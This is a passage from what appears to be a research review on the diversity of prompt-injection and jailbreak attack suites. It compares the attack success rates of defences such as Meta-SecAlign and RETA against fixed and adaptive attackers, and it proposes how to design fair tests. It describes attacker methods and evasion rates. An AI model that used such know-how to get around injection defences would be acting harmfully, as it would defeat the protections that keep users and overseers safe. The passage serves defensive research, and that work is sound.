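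In the same study, a defender trained only on fixed templates had an ASR of 26.0% on the five test families, compared with 4.19% for one trained on attacks from the diversity-rewarded attacker. On a smaller test with an adaptive attacker, the rates were 50.0% and 17.5%. These differences are large, but diversity may not explain all of the gap, because the generated attacks may also have been stronger or better suited to the target. The 4.19% and its accompanying usefulness score are also identical to those of a differently trained defender elsewhere in the paper, so one of the entries may be a copying error.

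### Other evidence on training

The best-controlled evidence comes from *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas et al., 2026), the jailbreak study on which the dictionary method is based. According to Damianakis and Psounis, it found that robustness to unseen attacks improves as a training set covers more attack skills, even when the size of the set stays fixed. Size alone therefore can't explain why the broader sets worked better.

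Narrow training can sometimes generalize well. Damianakis and Psounis note that the makers of SecAlign, a method for training models to resist prompt injection, used only two simple types of attack and reported robustness to stronger, unseen ones. Adaptive attackers later broke its successor, Meta-SecAlign. He, Wang and colleagues tested that successor alongside their own finished defender, RETA, which they trained on varied attacks and also taught to check each action against the user's task:

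| Target model and test | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | RETA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, fixed attacks | 33.3% | 3.52% | 2.90% |
| Qwen, adaptive attacks | 32.1% | 12.5% | 2.92% |
| Llama, fixed attacks | 13.5% | 2.67% | 1.76% |
| Llama, adaptive attacks | 14.2% | 5.00% | 3.75% |

All figures are average attack success rates (ASRs) over test cases. On fixed attacks, the two defences are nearly equal, so a tester who used only these would see little benefit from varied training. On adaptive attacks, the gap is much larger for Qwen but not for Llama, where it is about three successes out of 240. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of varied attacks from that of the added reasoning.

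Variety in wording may not be enough. Damianakis and Psounis describe a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic trained early versions of the model to recognize injections in tool results, and these versions became more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pasted. Because PIAtlas ignores where an injection appears, a training set could cover all of PIAtlas's techniques and still have this gap.

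### The evidence for each measure

Studies have compared some of the measures with practical outcomes, but the comparisons vary greatly in quality:

| Measure | Outcome | What researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between successful prompts | ASR on the same target | Attack methods in *OpenRT* | Weak positive correlation |
| Distance between unsafe responses | ASR after safety training | Hajra and colleagues' three sampling methods | Most diverse set did best, but set sizes differed |
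| Novelty relative to a learned dictionary | ASR on an unseen attack family after training | One run with a diversity reward and one without | Slightly better at the end, much worse at the start |
| Coverage of attack skills | Robustness to unseen jailbreaks after training | Training sets of equal size | Broader coverage did better |
| Coverage of PIAtlas techniques | Scenarios broken | Two versions of AUTOPI | Broader search did worse on one benchmark and slightly better on another |
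| Estimates of unfound failures | Known totals or later discoveries | Planted errors in data, and software fuzzing | Close in one case, too low in another |
| Expected cardinality and effective diversity | Strength of game-playing agents | Training methods for games | Mixed, with no test on red teaming |

Text distance is common in training, although little evidence supports it. *PIPETTE* (2026) notes that recent attackers trained by reinforcement learning counter repetition by encouraging differences in surface text. Google DeepMind has moved away from this for Gemini 4. Damianakis and Psounis report that its red-teaming system is rewarded for new manipulation techniques rather than new wordings, but Google has not published the list of strategies or any coverage results.

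The evidence for game-based measures comes from games, where researchers mostly tested whether the measures help produce agents that are hard to beat. A red team instead wants to find many separate failures, and no study discussed here tests whether suites with higher game-based scores find more of them. The value of the attacker-target game is easier to justify as a measure because it is itself a success rate, but whether it predicts results on new targets is also untested.

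### Designing a fair test

A fair test would compare attack suites that differ in diversity and as little else as possible. Testers could start with a large pool of attacks that have each succeeded in repeated trials. They could then draw many suites of equal size, some with high diversity scores and some with low. The suites should be matched on average attack success rate (ASR), text length and mix of goals. Testers should compute every score before seeing any outcomes and record the encoder, taxonomy and targets used.

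The final test should use techniques and targets that were not used to build the suites. For example, testers could choose ten PIAtlas techniques, remove every attack that uses any of them from the pool, and use those attacks only at the end. Held-out targets should include models from other developers, since a new version of a model used to build the suites may share its weaknesses.

PIMiner built its library of strategies using 20 of the 41 scenarios in the IPI Arena benchmark. Over all 41, PIMiner broke 16 and AUTOPI's sweep broke 14. On the 21 scenarios that PIMiner had not used, the order reversed, with 9 for PIMiner and 10 for the sweep. These numbers are too small to say which attacker is better, but they show that including scenarios an attacker was built on can change a ranking.

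When tests let attackers search, each attacker should get the same amount of compute, including any used for training. Comparing attackers at equal numbers of attempts can be misleading because some use far more compute per attempt. On AgentDojo, the compute AUTOPI's sweep used for 529 attempts per scenario was enough for only 41 by CtH and 32 by PIMiner. The budget also has to be large enough to produce successes that can be compared. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li tested attackers that could change their approach over several rounds. When they counted only the first round, ASR was between 0% and 1%, which would leave almost no successes for comparing suites.

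To count the failures each suite finds, testers need a way to apply the rule that two finds are the same if one repair fixes both. For a language model, they could train a copy of the target to resist the first attack, then replay the second. They might count the two as one failure mode if the second attack's ASR falls by more than half, after allowing for the average fall among unrelated attacks. They should set this threshold in advance and hide from the graders which suite produced each attack. Testers could also plant weaknesses in some targets, much as Dong planted errors in data, so that they know how many there are to find.

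To measure the effect on defences, testers need to train copies of the same model on the different suites, with equal numbers of examples and training steps. They should then test each copy against an adaptive attacker that uses the held-out techniques. They should also measure how well each copy does ordinary tasks, since a model can resist injections by failing to do anything useful.

One training run per suite is not enough. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of σ and testers want to detect an average difference of δ, the number of runs they need for each group is roughly

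$$n\approx\frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

If attack success rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, about 16 runs per group are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. The comparison by He, Wang and colleagues had a final difference of that size, but only one run per group.

Testers should then check whether a diversity score predicts the results better than ASR and suite size alone. They should analyze failures found and robustness after training separately, because a suite with many rare, unrelated failures could be excellent for finding failures but contain too few examples of each for a model to learn from.
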